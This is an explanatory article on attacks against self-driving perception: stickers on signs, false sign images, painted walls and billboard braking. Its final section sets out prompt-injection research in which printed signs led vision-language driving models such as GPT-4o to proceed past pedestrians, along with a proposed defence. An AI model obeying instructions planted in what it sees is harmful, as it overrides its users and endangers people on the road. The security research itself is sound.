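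There are good reasons to build a car this way. A truck may block the view of a stop sign just before the car reaches it, and the driver still has to stop. A new speed limit starts at the sign, so the three cars that could read limits displayed the new one only as they drove past the sign.

Because the same design also stores false signs, a car that detects one for a second can keep applying it until it passes the sign's apparent location, even if the image disappeared long before. A requirement to ignore false signs would therefore have to cover signs the car has stored as well as those in front of its camera.

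Memory also makes hiding attacks much harder. The car stores a sign after detecting it once, so a sticker has to hide the sign every time the car has a chance to detect it, while an appearing attack only has to work once.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. C1 had no lasting memory, yet all six hiding attacks on it failed. C2, the only car that the stickers fooled, had one. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor. The stickers may also not have transferred to some of the cars' recognition models.

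The team also discusses, but did not test, signs altered to look like different signs. If a car reads a stickered sign as one thing from far away and another from close up, the result depends on the software. If the software keeps its first reading, an attack has to work at a distance. If it replaces that reading with a later one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work at close range. With a stop sign, a driver might see both signs displayed together or alternately.

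### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

The effect of memory can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each chance with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, so its overall chance is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its chance of success is therefore

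1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows what happens to two attacks that each work half the time, so that *p* = 0.5.

| Chances to detect (*n*) | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Suppose a pattern works half the time at each of ten independent chances. It would hide a real sign at all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, and would fail to make a false sign appear at least once just as rarely. To hide a sign half the time, an attacker would need a pattern that works 93% of the time at each chance, while a pattern that works 7% of the time would be enough to create a false sign half the time.

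Treating the chances as independent exaggerates the gap. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart look almost the same, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the other. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, they would amount to one chance, and both attacks would succeed half the time. If they fell into two independent groups of five, with the same outcome within each group, the row for *n* = 2 would apply. Real cars presumably fall between complete independence and identical outcomes.

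Wang and colleagues' own formulas are close to this model, but they take the number of chances from the car's speed and allow the attack to work better at some distances than at others. Let *d* be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* its speed, and *t* the shortest time in which it can store a detection. The number of chances is then

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

They divide the approach into *s* stretches of road and measure the attack's success in each, from *f*₁ to *f*ₛ. Their measure of hiding, SysHA, can be written as

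SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₛ)^(*m*/*s*)

SysAA, the measure for appearing attacks, is

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₛ)]^(*m*/*s*)

If the attack works equally well in every stretch, these reduce to the simple model with *n* equal to *m*. A car at 30 mph that can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it gets about 4.5 chances. An attack that works half the time would then hide a sign in about 4.5% of approaches and create one in about 95.5%. To get ten chances at that speed, the car would have to store a sign in 0.22 seconds. The experiments don't rule this out, because they showed only that one second was enough. Wang and colleagues used two to five chances in their own illustration, which already gives a gap of up to 93.8 percentage points between the rates of creating and hiding a sign.

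The two methods give different results when an attack's success varies with distance. For example, an attack might never work in the far half of the car's approach and always work in the near half. Its average success rate would be 50%, so the simple model with two chances would predict 25% for hiding and 75% for appearing. Wang and colleagues' measures would give 0% and 100%. The car stores the genuine sign while still far away, so hiding the sign later has no effect, but it also stores a false sign that appears only at close range.

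The team printed the RP2 hiding pattern and tested it outdoors on the research model it was designed for. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but fell to 6.6% once the team allowed for memory. The same adjustment lowered the FTE pattern's success rate from 47.5% to 5.2%, and that of SIB, the strongest of the three, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

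Accounting for memory can change which attack looks more effective. The SIB paper includes one method for hiding signs and another for making false signs appear. The hiding method looks better when judged frame by frame. But with memory included, and on models the patterns were not designed for, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and appearing 64.2%. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures from tests on research models and did not try an appearing attack on any of their four cars.

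### Patterns that people do not read as signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like an advertising logo or graffiti but that a recognition model detects as a particular traffic sign. Such a picture could go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, without anyone touching a real sign.

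They tested two production cars from unnamed leading brands. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so they concentrated on a 5 km/h speed limit sign and also tried a sign that warns of children crossing. They placed the pictures either straight ahead of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the cars' displays. Between runs they moved the car away from the site until its memory had cleared, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs.

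The contrast between 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones is what we would expect from the memory argument. But the two studies used different cars and different signs, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Ma and colleagues also designed their pictures to transfer between models. Frame by frame, their stop-sign pictures succeeded 82.7% of the time on average across eight research detectors, against 17.0% for the older SIB method. Better pictures may therefore account for part of the difference between the two studies.

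The tests on production cars also checked only what appeared on the display, not whether a false sign would affect driving. Ma and colleagues tested that in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs, and never for the older patterns. They attribute the difference mainly to range. On one research detector, the new picture worked steadily from up to 30 metres away, but the SIB pattern worked from only about 15, which leaves little time to affect a decision. Nobody has shown this effect on driving with a production car in traffic, where a sudden stop or a 5 km/h limit on a motorway would be most dangerous.

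People were harder to fool than the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that one of the new pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so the pictures would not blend in especially well. In a separate experiment, the team removed one feature at a time from descriptions of a stop sign and generated pictures from what was left. When the description left out the word "STOP", people recognised only 19% of the pictures as stop signs, while the recognition model still detected 82%. The model depended more on shape and colour. A car that also read the lettering might therefore reject some of these pictures, but reading the lettering would not help with Carr's shirt, which has the right word on it.

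Any such check is harder to get right when the car remembers signs, because a single false detection is enough to store one. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a false sign during an approach, each with probability 0.5. A filter that removes nine out of ten false detections lowers that probability to 0.05, but the false sign still gets into memory in 40% of approaches. To get below 1%, the filter would have to remove about 99.8% of false detections, and a filter that strict would probably reject some genuine signs too.

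Software could instead require three detections before it stores a sign. With the weaker filter, this would cut the false sign's success rate from 40% to about 1%. But it would also make real signs easier to hide with a sticker, because the software would ignore a sign it had detected only once or twice. On the same assumptions, a sticker with a 50% chance of preventing each of ten possible detections would hide the sign in 5.5% of approaches instead of 0.1%.

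## Painted roads and pictures of people

A rule about official signs doesn't help with realistic pictures of roads and people, because the pictures don't give the car instructions. Such pictures matter only if the car responds dangerously to them.

### Mark Rober's wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes YouTube videos, blocked a road with a wall painted to match the road, sky and scenery around it. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance system, drove through the wall without braking, according to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025). A Lexus test vehicle from the lidar maker Luminar stopped in front of the wall.

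The wall was the last of six tests. Gizmodo's *Tesla's Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test* reports that the Tesla was going about 40 mph. The other five tests used a child-sized dummy in the car's path. The Tesla stopped when the dummy stood still, ran out suddenly or had bright lights around it, but hit it in fog and in heavy rain. The Lexus passed all six. Gizmodo describes the video as close to an advertisement for lidar, and Luminar promoted it.

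Critics quoted by Futurism objected that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. The video's title refers to a self-driving car, but Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 systems, so the crash is evidence about driver assistance. The comparison with the Lexus is also imprecise, because the two cars differed in their software as well as their sensors. Singh's *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video* describes the Lexus's software only as "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software".

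Other critics claimed that Autopilot was off when the car hit the wall. NDTV reports that Rober posted raw footage and wrote that the system disengaged 17 frames before impact, while his feet were off both pedals. Electrek concludes that Autopilot was active and switched itself off less than a second before the crash. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, the system disengaged 0.57 seconds before impact, when a car travelling at 40 mph would have been about 10 metres from the wall. Even with hard braking from there, the car would still have hit the wall at about 30 mph. The late disengagement therefore can't explain the crash, because Autopilot should have started braking well before then.

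The number of runs is a more serious problem. *Busted* (2025), from the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla North, quotes a viewer who noticed that Autopilot was engaged at 39 mph in the video but at 42 mph, and much closer to the wall, in the crash footage. That suggests at least two takes. One crash shows that the system could fail to detect the wall, but not how often it would.

### Repeats with newer Teslas

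Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test later that month with FSD switched on. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* that a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2 never stopped on its own, so Paul had to brake in every run. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and FSD 13 showed the obstacle on its screen early and stopped by itself each time.

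The Model Y did detect the wall when it was inches away, Carscoops reports, and Rober suggested that its ultrasonic parking sensors might have been responsible. FSD did no better than Autopilot on the older car, which weakens the objection that Rober chose the wrong software.

It isn't clear why the Cybertruck succeeded. Its computer, software and cameras were all newer, but MotorBiscuit also notes that its runs took place in the evening, and a picture that blends into the scenery in the afternoon may stand out in different light. Supercar Blondie says Paul also tested a 2024 Model Y with Hardware 4, which stopped every time too. That would be a better comparison because the model is the same, but the other reports of his test mention only the older Model Y and the Cybertruck.

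Older cars don't necessarily get the improvement. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Tesla's latest software worked only on Hardware 4. Two cars with "Full Self-Driving" could therefore respond to the same wall in opposite ways. A test result applies only to the combination of hardware and software tested.

### Telling a flat picture from a real scene

A photograph of a painted road, taken from the right spot, can be identical to a photograph of a real one. Monocular depth estimation, which works out distances from one camera's image, then has no physical cues to distinguish the two. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) states that a single image doesn't contain enough physical cues for depth. A neural network has to fill the gap with what it learned from other scenes. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*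 (2022) illustrates this with a white car pasted into a street photograph at different positions and sizes. The higher and smaller the copy, the farther away the network estimated it to be.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional. They tested six networks that estimate depth from a single image, and all six produced false depth on flat surfaces. In one driving scene, a network correctly identified the road as flat from the whole image but detected nonexistent obstacles when given only the part with the pattern. A car whose view is partly blocked might make the same mistake. Pictures on flat surfaces can therefore cause false reactions as well as missed detections. However, the study tested networks on photographs and did not test a car.

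A car can do better if it measures distance or compares several images. Suppose a car is travelling at 17.9 metres per second (40 mph) towards a wall 60 metres ahead, and a tree painted on the wall looks 300 metres away. The car's cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier examples.

| Measurement | Real tree, 300 m away | Painted tree, 60 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a lidar echo to return | 2,000 nanoseconds | 400 nanoseconds |
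| Shift between two cameras 30 cm apart | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| Growth in the camera image | 6% a second | 30% a second |

Lidar gives the most direct evidence that the scene is painted on a wall, because even pulses aimed at the painted sky return an echo, whereas real sky returns none.

The second row of the table uses stereo vision. Two cameras side by side record an object at slightly different places in their images, and the shift is *f* × *B* / *Z* pixels, where *B* is the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the object. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked well on painted, printed and replayed pictures. Single-image methods got the shift wrong by more than five pixels in 25% to 82% of the image, compared with 3% to 7% for methods that match two images. The methods did not all have the same training, so the comparison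 isn't entirely even. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the real scenes were mostly table-top and indoor ones, which are very different from a wall at 60 metres.

Stereo has its own weakness with glass and mirrors. On a separate set of images, the stereo methods made errors of that size in nearly half of the transparent regions but only about a tenth of the rest.

A single moving camera can also provide the evidence, as in the last row of the table. An object at sideways distance *X* and forward distance *Z* appears *x* = *f* × *X* / *Z* pixels from the point the car is heading towards. As the car approaches at speed *v*, *Z* shrinks and *x* grows, at a rate of

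*x* × *v* / *Z*

pixels per second. Divided by *x*, this gives a proportional growth rate of *v*/*Z*. In a real scene *Z* varies, so a nearby kerb spreads outwards quickly and a distant tree hardly moves. This difference is called parallax. On a wall at distance *d*, the painted kerb and the painted tree are equally far away, and the whole picture expands at the same rate, *v*/*d*.

The software can also use the expansion rate to work out the time until contact, without knowing the distance or the speed. At 30% a second, contact is 1/0.30 seconds away, or a little over three seconds.

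Over ten frames, or a third of a second, a painted tree 100 pixels from the centre of expansion moves 11 pixels outwards, while a real tree moves 2. That difference is easy to measure. But the vanishing point of a painted road is usually close to that centre, where painted and real objects both move so little that the difference is nearly impossible to measure. The best evidence that a road is painted is near the edges of the picture, including places where the painted lane lines no longer join up with the real ones.

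Even when a network has this evidence, it may not use it. Two of the models that Yao and colleagues tested combine several views of a scene, but still made errors of more than five pixels in about 37% of the image because they relied heavily on how things looked in each view. A stored map doesn't help either. In Rober's test, the road did continue behind the wall, so a map would have matched the painting.

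### How early the car must recognise the wall

Suppose the software takes 0.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 17.9 metres per second, the car travels 9 metres during the delay and another 17.9²/(2 × 7), or about 23 metres, while braking. The software therefore has to recognise the wall when the car is at least 32 metres away, about 1.8 seconds before the car would hit it without braking.

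A car that recognises the wall at 60 metres has 28 metres to spare, or around 47 frames at 30 frames a second. One that recognises it at 20 metres will still hit it at about 29 mph.

The latest possible moment is 0.5 + *v*/(2*a*) seconds before contact, where *a* is the braking rate. The table compares braking rates of 7 and 4 metres per second squared. The lower rate is plausible on a wet road.

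| Speed | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed | Time before contact | Expansion rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 7 | 32 m | 1.8 s | 56% a second |
| 40 mph | 4 | 49 m | 2.7 s | 37% a second |
| 70 mph | 7 | 86 m | 2.7 s | 37% a second |
| 70 mph | 4 | 138 m | 4.4 s | 23% a second |

The last column shows that cameras have a harder task at higher speeds. At any given distance, the picture expands faster for a faster car, but that car also has to decide whether to brake while it is farther away. At that distance, the picture expands more slowly than it does for a slow car at its own deadline. Paul's tests at a single site therefore can't show that the Cybertruck would have stopped from motorway speed.

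### Braking for pictures of people and vehicles

The opposite error has happened on public roads. A Li Auto L9, a Chinese SUV, braked automatically for vans pictured on a billboard above the road and stopped under a bridge. According to CarExpert, the owner says another car then hit it from behind. No one was hurt. Carscoops reports that the owner asked for 20,000 yuan (about $2,756) in compensation and Li Auto offered 4,000. The company admitted that its system had mistaken an advertisement for a real vehicle, and promised to improve the software.

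This is the best-documented case because the manufacturer accepted the explanation. In Sydney in 2020, a Tesla on Autopilot reportedly kept stopping for a picture of the radio presenter Ben Fordham on a bus. The car supposedly treated the picture as a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus. EFTM (2020) traces the story to a tweet. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* quotes Fordham repeating it on his show, but he wasn't in the car.

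In a thinly documented British case, a driverless vehicle reportedly made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of actors on a bus. They were part of an advertisement for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film released in 2015, so the stop may have happened many years ago. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* relays the story from the *Telegraph*. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the account to John McDermid, a professor who advises the government on autonomous vehicles. Its headline blames Waymo, but DM News names no manufacturer.

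In the Ben-Gurion experiments, a Tesla made the same kind of mistake when it braked for a projected pedestrian. Someone had to set up that projector, whereas bus advertisements are already on the streets, and nobody designed them to fool cars.

Flatness is a less reliable clue for people than for roads. Suppose a real pedestrian is standing 30 centimetres in front of a bus that is 30 metres away. With the two cameras from the earlier example, the bus shifts by 10 pixels between images and the pedestrian by 10.1, a difference too small to rely on. Lidar is more likely to distinguish them, because the pedestrian's echo arrives 2 nanoseconds before the bus's. Software that ignored every human figure at roughly the same distance as a flat surface would no longer brake for bus advertisements, but it might also ignore somebody squeezing past the bus.

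Movement over time gives better evidence, because a printed figure keeps the same pose and stays at the same place on the bus. A real person may stand still too, so a car that is unsure can slow down gently while it collects more frames. On a motorway, even slowing gently can be risky, as the Li Auto driver found.

### Would a human driver be fooled?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough for a self-driving car. The Autopian's *Watch A Tesla And A Lidar-Equipped Car* replies that human limits are no reason to limit a machine. The comparison with people still matters because regulators may judge an automated car against a careful human driver.

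People do misjudge depth in pictures. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) explains that the brain infers a three-dimensional scene from flat images on the retina, using rules of thumb, such as perspective, shading and relative size, that can go wrong. A good enough painting might therefore fool someone who looked at it briefly from one spot.

A driver approaching a painted wall can see the picture expand, as a camera can, and also gets a small stereo signal from having two eyes. If the eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, the angle between their lines of sight is about a tenth of a degree larger for a wall 32 metres away than for a real tree at 300 metres. People with good binocular vision can detect much smaller differences in laboratory tests.

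This suggests that an attentive driver would probably notice the wall, but it doesn't show that they would notice it in time. At 40 mph, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to recognise the wall from about 50 metres away to stop before hitting it. A reader commenting under The Autopian's article bet that alert drivers would spot it almost immediately every time. That bet isn't evidence, but the reader also made the good suggestion of repeating the test with human drivers and no driver assistance.

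### Requiring lidar or requiring the result

Rober's wall looks like a strong argument for making lidar compulsory. A New Jersey bill comes close to doing so. Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, says the bill would require both lidar and cameras, which would shut out Tesla's camera-only robotaxi.

Section 4(e) of the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would require fully autonomous vehicles in a three-year pilot programme to have cameras and "two distinct sensing modalities". It doesn't name lidar, so radar and some third kind of sensor might qualify. The bill is still in the Senate's budget committee, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*.

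More importantly for painted walls, the extra sensors have to detect and track obstacles "in the event of failure of the camera system". A camera that records a painted wall is working correctly, and the error occurs when software interprets the image. Unless "failure" includes that error, a manufacturer could comply with backup sensors that take over only when a camera breaks, and the car could still drive into the wall.

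The general case for a second kind of sensor is stronger than the case for this clause. DeMattia reports in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* that Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist and the bill's main sponsor, doesn't think there is enough evidence that one type of sensor with software can handle what humans can. Mud or snow can cover a camera. Lidar works even against pictures that no engineer thought to test, and an inspector can check in a few minutes that a car has it.

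Lidar, however, can't read the colours or lettering on a sign. Its pulses may pass through glass or reflect off a mirror away from the sensor. Fog also scatters laser light, although the Lexus passed Rober's fog test. According to Gizmodo's summary, Tesla argues that lidar costs too much, needs more data processing and distracts developers from improving computer vision.

How much a sensor helps also depends on how the software responds to it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its lidar had detected her as early as six seconds before impact, Hackaday (2018) reports. That is more than three times the warning needed in the 40 mph example. But the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and Uber had disabled emergency braking. Teslas at the time also had a radar that could have helped, but Hackaday reports that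 their software gave more weight to cameras at speed, so that the cars wouldn't brake for every roadside billboard.

A rule about results would avoid this problem by requiring the car to stop for the wall, whatever sensors it uses. The Cybertruck would get credit for stopping with cameras alone, and a car like Uber's would fail despite its lidar. Engineers could also adopt better sensors without waiting for a change in the law. The US transport department seems to be moving in this direction. Its September 2026 strategy promises an early step towards performance standards for automated driving, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), though the strategy is not binding.

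But results are much harder to check than equipment. A few stops in front of one wall are weak evidence about other pictures, speeds and light, and a software update could change how the car behaves. Even a car that stopped in 30 out of 30 runs could still fail nearly 10% of the time. Requiring results is still better, because a painted wall is dangerous only if the car hits it. Until regulators have a test they can trust, it would be reasonable to require a distance sensor, as long as the car has to use its measurements even when the cameras are working.

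## Written instructions read by language-model driving systems

Lidar can reveal that a painted road is a wall, but it can't show whether a board with an instruction to turn right is legitimate, because the board has the same shape whether a road crew or a prankster put it there. A traffic-sign classifier would probably ignore the unfamiliar wording, but a vision-language model can read almost any words in view and may act on them.

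### How words on a sign become a command

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the camera picture into lists of numbers. A text encoder does the same to the developer's written instructions, such as a question about what the car should do next. A language model then processes both sets of numbers together and produces an answer. If *I* is the picture and *p* the developer's instructions, the answer is

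*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*))

where *V* is the image encoder, *T* the text encoder and *L* the language model.

The language model receives the words on a billboard through *V*(*I*) and the developer's words through *T*(*p*). Both can influence the answer, and *V*(*I*) does not record who wrote the billboard or whether they had any authority over traffic. Computer scientists call it indirect prompt injection when text in a model's surroundings changes what the model does. Chatbots have the same weakness when they read web pages that contain hidden instructions.

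### Signs that told a car to go ahead

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign could take over a model's driving decisions. They assumed an attacker who can put a sign in view of the vehicle's cameras but can't touch the vehicle or hack its software. The attacker doesn't know the model's inner workings, but knows its task and the developer's instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand, though an outsider would probably have trouble getting access to a commercial car's driving model.

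The team used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. They ran the driving task in DriveLM, a research system in which a model receives six photographs from around a car, answers questions about the scene and then chooses an action. The photographs came from a public collection recorded on city streets. In one typical scene, the car is waiting at a crosswalk while people cross, and the right answer is to brake. The team added a sign to the picture and counted a success whenever the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

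In two examples, GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on. When the team changed the colours of one of these signs but kept its wording, the model proceeded. The team therefore searched for effective combinations of wording and colour. The resulting signs worked 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o on the photographs used in the search, and about as often on new ones.

Wording mattered more than colour. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, the full method succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4o, and its wordings in plain colours still succeeded 66% of the time. An attacker might therefore get most of the effect from an ordinary-looking sign.

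The researchers also printed signs and tested them against a small robot car with a front camera. They placed a second robot car in its path, so that the correct decision was to stop, and put a sign either on that second car or beside the route. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer with and without a sign.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
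| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The evidence for GPT-4o is strong, because it rarely made these mistakes without a sign. The street-photograph result for InternVL2.5 is much weaker. That model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and its rates with and without a sign have overlapping margins of error of about 15 points each.

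The robot-car figures come from scoring the model's answers to individual photographs, so they are not collision rates. The team took the photographs with the car's camera in different lighting and positions. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the signs. A sign with irrelevant words would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the command from the effect of having any text in view.

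GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that the command on the sign affected its answers. One explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. Better obstacle detection alone would not have prevented this wrong answer, because the model had already detected the vehicle.

The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so some passers-by might not understand a sign that a car would act on. In another example, GPT-4o recommended stopping at a real stop sign, but recommended turning left once the researchers added their own sign nearby.

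### "TURN RIGHT" and "Road Closed"

A model that ignored every written instruction would resist this attack but miss warnings it needs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied both errors together in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* They use "trust boundary confusion" to mean a model's inability to tell whether its user's instruction or the text in front of it should take priority.

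Three street scenes, all containing the words "TURN RIGHT", illustrate the problem of interpreting written instructions. In the first, the words direct the car around a roadblock. In the second, they are on a parking sign that has nothing to do with the car's journey. In the third, somebody has planted them to send the car off a cliff. Because the wording is identical, the car has to use the rest of the scene to decide whether to obey.

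The team then edited real street photographs to test a driving model that received six camera views and an instruction from its user. When the user told it to drive ahead and a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", the model turned right. When the user told it to drive forward and a sign read "Road Closed", the model drove on. These are single cases, so they don't show how common either error is. Making a model generally more or less responsive to text wouldn't be enough to fix both, since that would tend to reduce one error and increase the other.

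The proposed defence splits the decision into three calls to the model:

1. The first call lists any text and symbols in the picture that might matter, without acting on them.
2. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and labels them helpful or misleading.
3. The third makes the plan. It follows the text if the label is "helpful", and otherwise disregards the text and follows the user.

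Chang and colleagues measured error rates on image editing and household robot tasks, not on driving. Misleading text was meant to change the task. Helpful text gave a reason not to carry it out, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use. The table shows how often the models followed misleading text and how often they ignored helpful text, before and after the team added the defence. The figures for ignored text are 100% minus the published rate at which the models followed helpful text.

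| Model | Obeyed misleading text, before → after | Ignored helpful text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 35.0% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 96.3% → 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 54.7% → 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 90.7% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% → 0.7% | 98.0% → 10.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% → 2.3% | 95.0% → 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 62.0% |

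Before the defence was applied, ignoring useful text was much more common than the other error. GPT-5 read the words well but hardly ever used them in its plans. This seems to contradict the *CHAI* results, in which signs easily swayed GPT-4o. The difference probably comes from the set-up. In these tests, Chang and colleagues used plain lettering and gave each model a clear instruction that competed with the text. The DriveLM question about what the car should do is more open, and Burbano and colleagues had selected their signs because they worked. A real driving model is probably somewhere in between, because it has a route to follow but must keep deciding what to do next.

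The judging step is essential. When the researchers used only the first call, which makes the model focus on text, six of the seven models followed misleading text more often than with no defence. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36%. Improving a car's ability to read signs without improving its ability to judge them could make the car easier to mislead.

The defence chose correctly in both street scenes, but two scenes are little evidence of how it would perform in traffic. It also needs three model calls in sequence instead of one, and a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres for every second of delay. The third step would need changing too. If the model classifies text as helpful, the defence hides the user's original instruction and plans from the text alone, but a car following a detour sign still needs its passenger's destination.

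### What language models do in road vehicles

Waymo and Mobileye describe vision-language models that advise the driving system without directly controlling the car. NVIDIA's models can produce a driving path, but the company intends the full-size versions for data centres. Other manufacturers may give language models a larger role.

Waymo is the clearest case of a company using such a model in a driverless service. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the model supplies "hints" about situations far outside the system's usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial awareness to work alone. A faster system that combines cameras, lidar and radar handles immediate reactions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge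 of Waymo's onboard software, also warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "hallucinate", or produce false output.

The word "hints" may understate the model's influence. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the language model and the sensor system both feed the component that generates the car's path. In the company's example, a burning vehicle leaves enough room to pass, but the language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to take a different route or turn around. The full-size model is too big to run on a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation.

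Waymo also has a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This should help against a sign with an instruction to drive into a crosswalk full of people, because the path would lead to a collision. It would probably help less against a false "Road Closed" sign. Turning around on a clear street can be legal and cause no collision, so the path might pass every check. Neither Waymo document reports a test with planted signs.

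Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, gives its language model a narrower role. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a model that sends "structured semantic guidance" to the planner but doesn't control the vehicle or output a path. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that this guidance might make the car drive more cautiously, stop it overtaking or lead it to give way more readily. If the guidance is limited to choices like these, a planted sign could make the car too cautious but couldn't directly make it move forward. Mobileye doesn't say whether the model is in any vehicle on sale.

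The chipmaker NVIDIA comes closest to giving a language model control of a car. Its Alpamayo models take in camera video and text, and produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds along with a written explanation. When NVIDIA announced them in January 2026, TechSpot reported that the platform would debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA and could control the steering, brakes and accelerator. But NVIDIA's documentation from August describes the models as "not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers can use them in the cloud or distil them into smaller models that run on a car. NVIDIA states that the CLA's driving software is a Level 2 system, so a human driver remains responsible.

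It isn't clear how much of a large model's response to written signs would carry over to a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model might lose the ability to read unusual signs, or it might learn to copy the large model's reactions to them. Language models may also soon be fast enough to control cars directly. NVIDIA reports that an early Alpamayo model completed road tests with a delay of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

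### How far the laboratory results apply

The *CHAI* results are good evidence about a system that lets a general-purpose model make driving decisions by itself, but they don't show how often a sign would fool a Waymo taxi, which has other sensors and a separate check on its path. Burbano and colleagues report a total of "over one hundred images" across their driving and drone tasks, and they didn't test a model trained specifically for driving. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently, as GPT-5 did in the household and image-editing tests.

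An attacker may not need to know as much as *CHAI* assumes. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested signs designed without knowledge of the user's task, which is closer to the position of someone who leaves a sign beside a road. On a small ground vehicle, the signs succeeded 80% to 98% of the time in navigation tasks. However, the team counted a success whenever the model's answer contained a particular word, which is much easier to achieve than a dangerous manoeuvre.

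The attack worked much better when the sign filled more of the image. In a simulated city, it succeeded 72% to 98% of the time across six models when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, but only 0% to 8% of the time when the object filled 3%.

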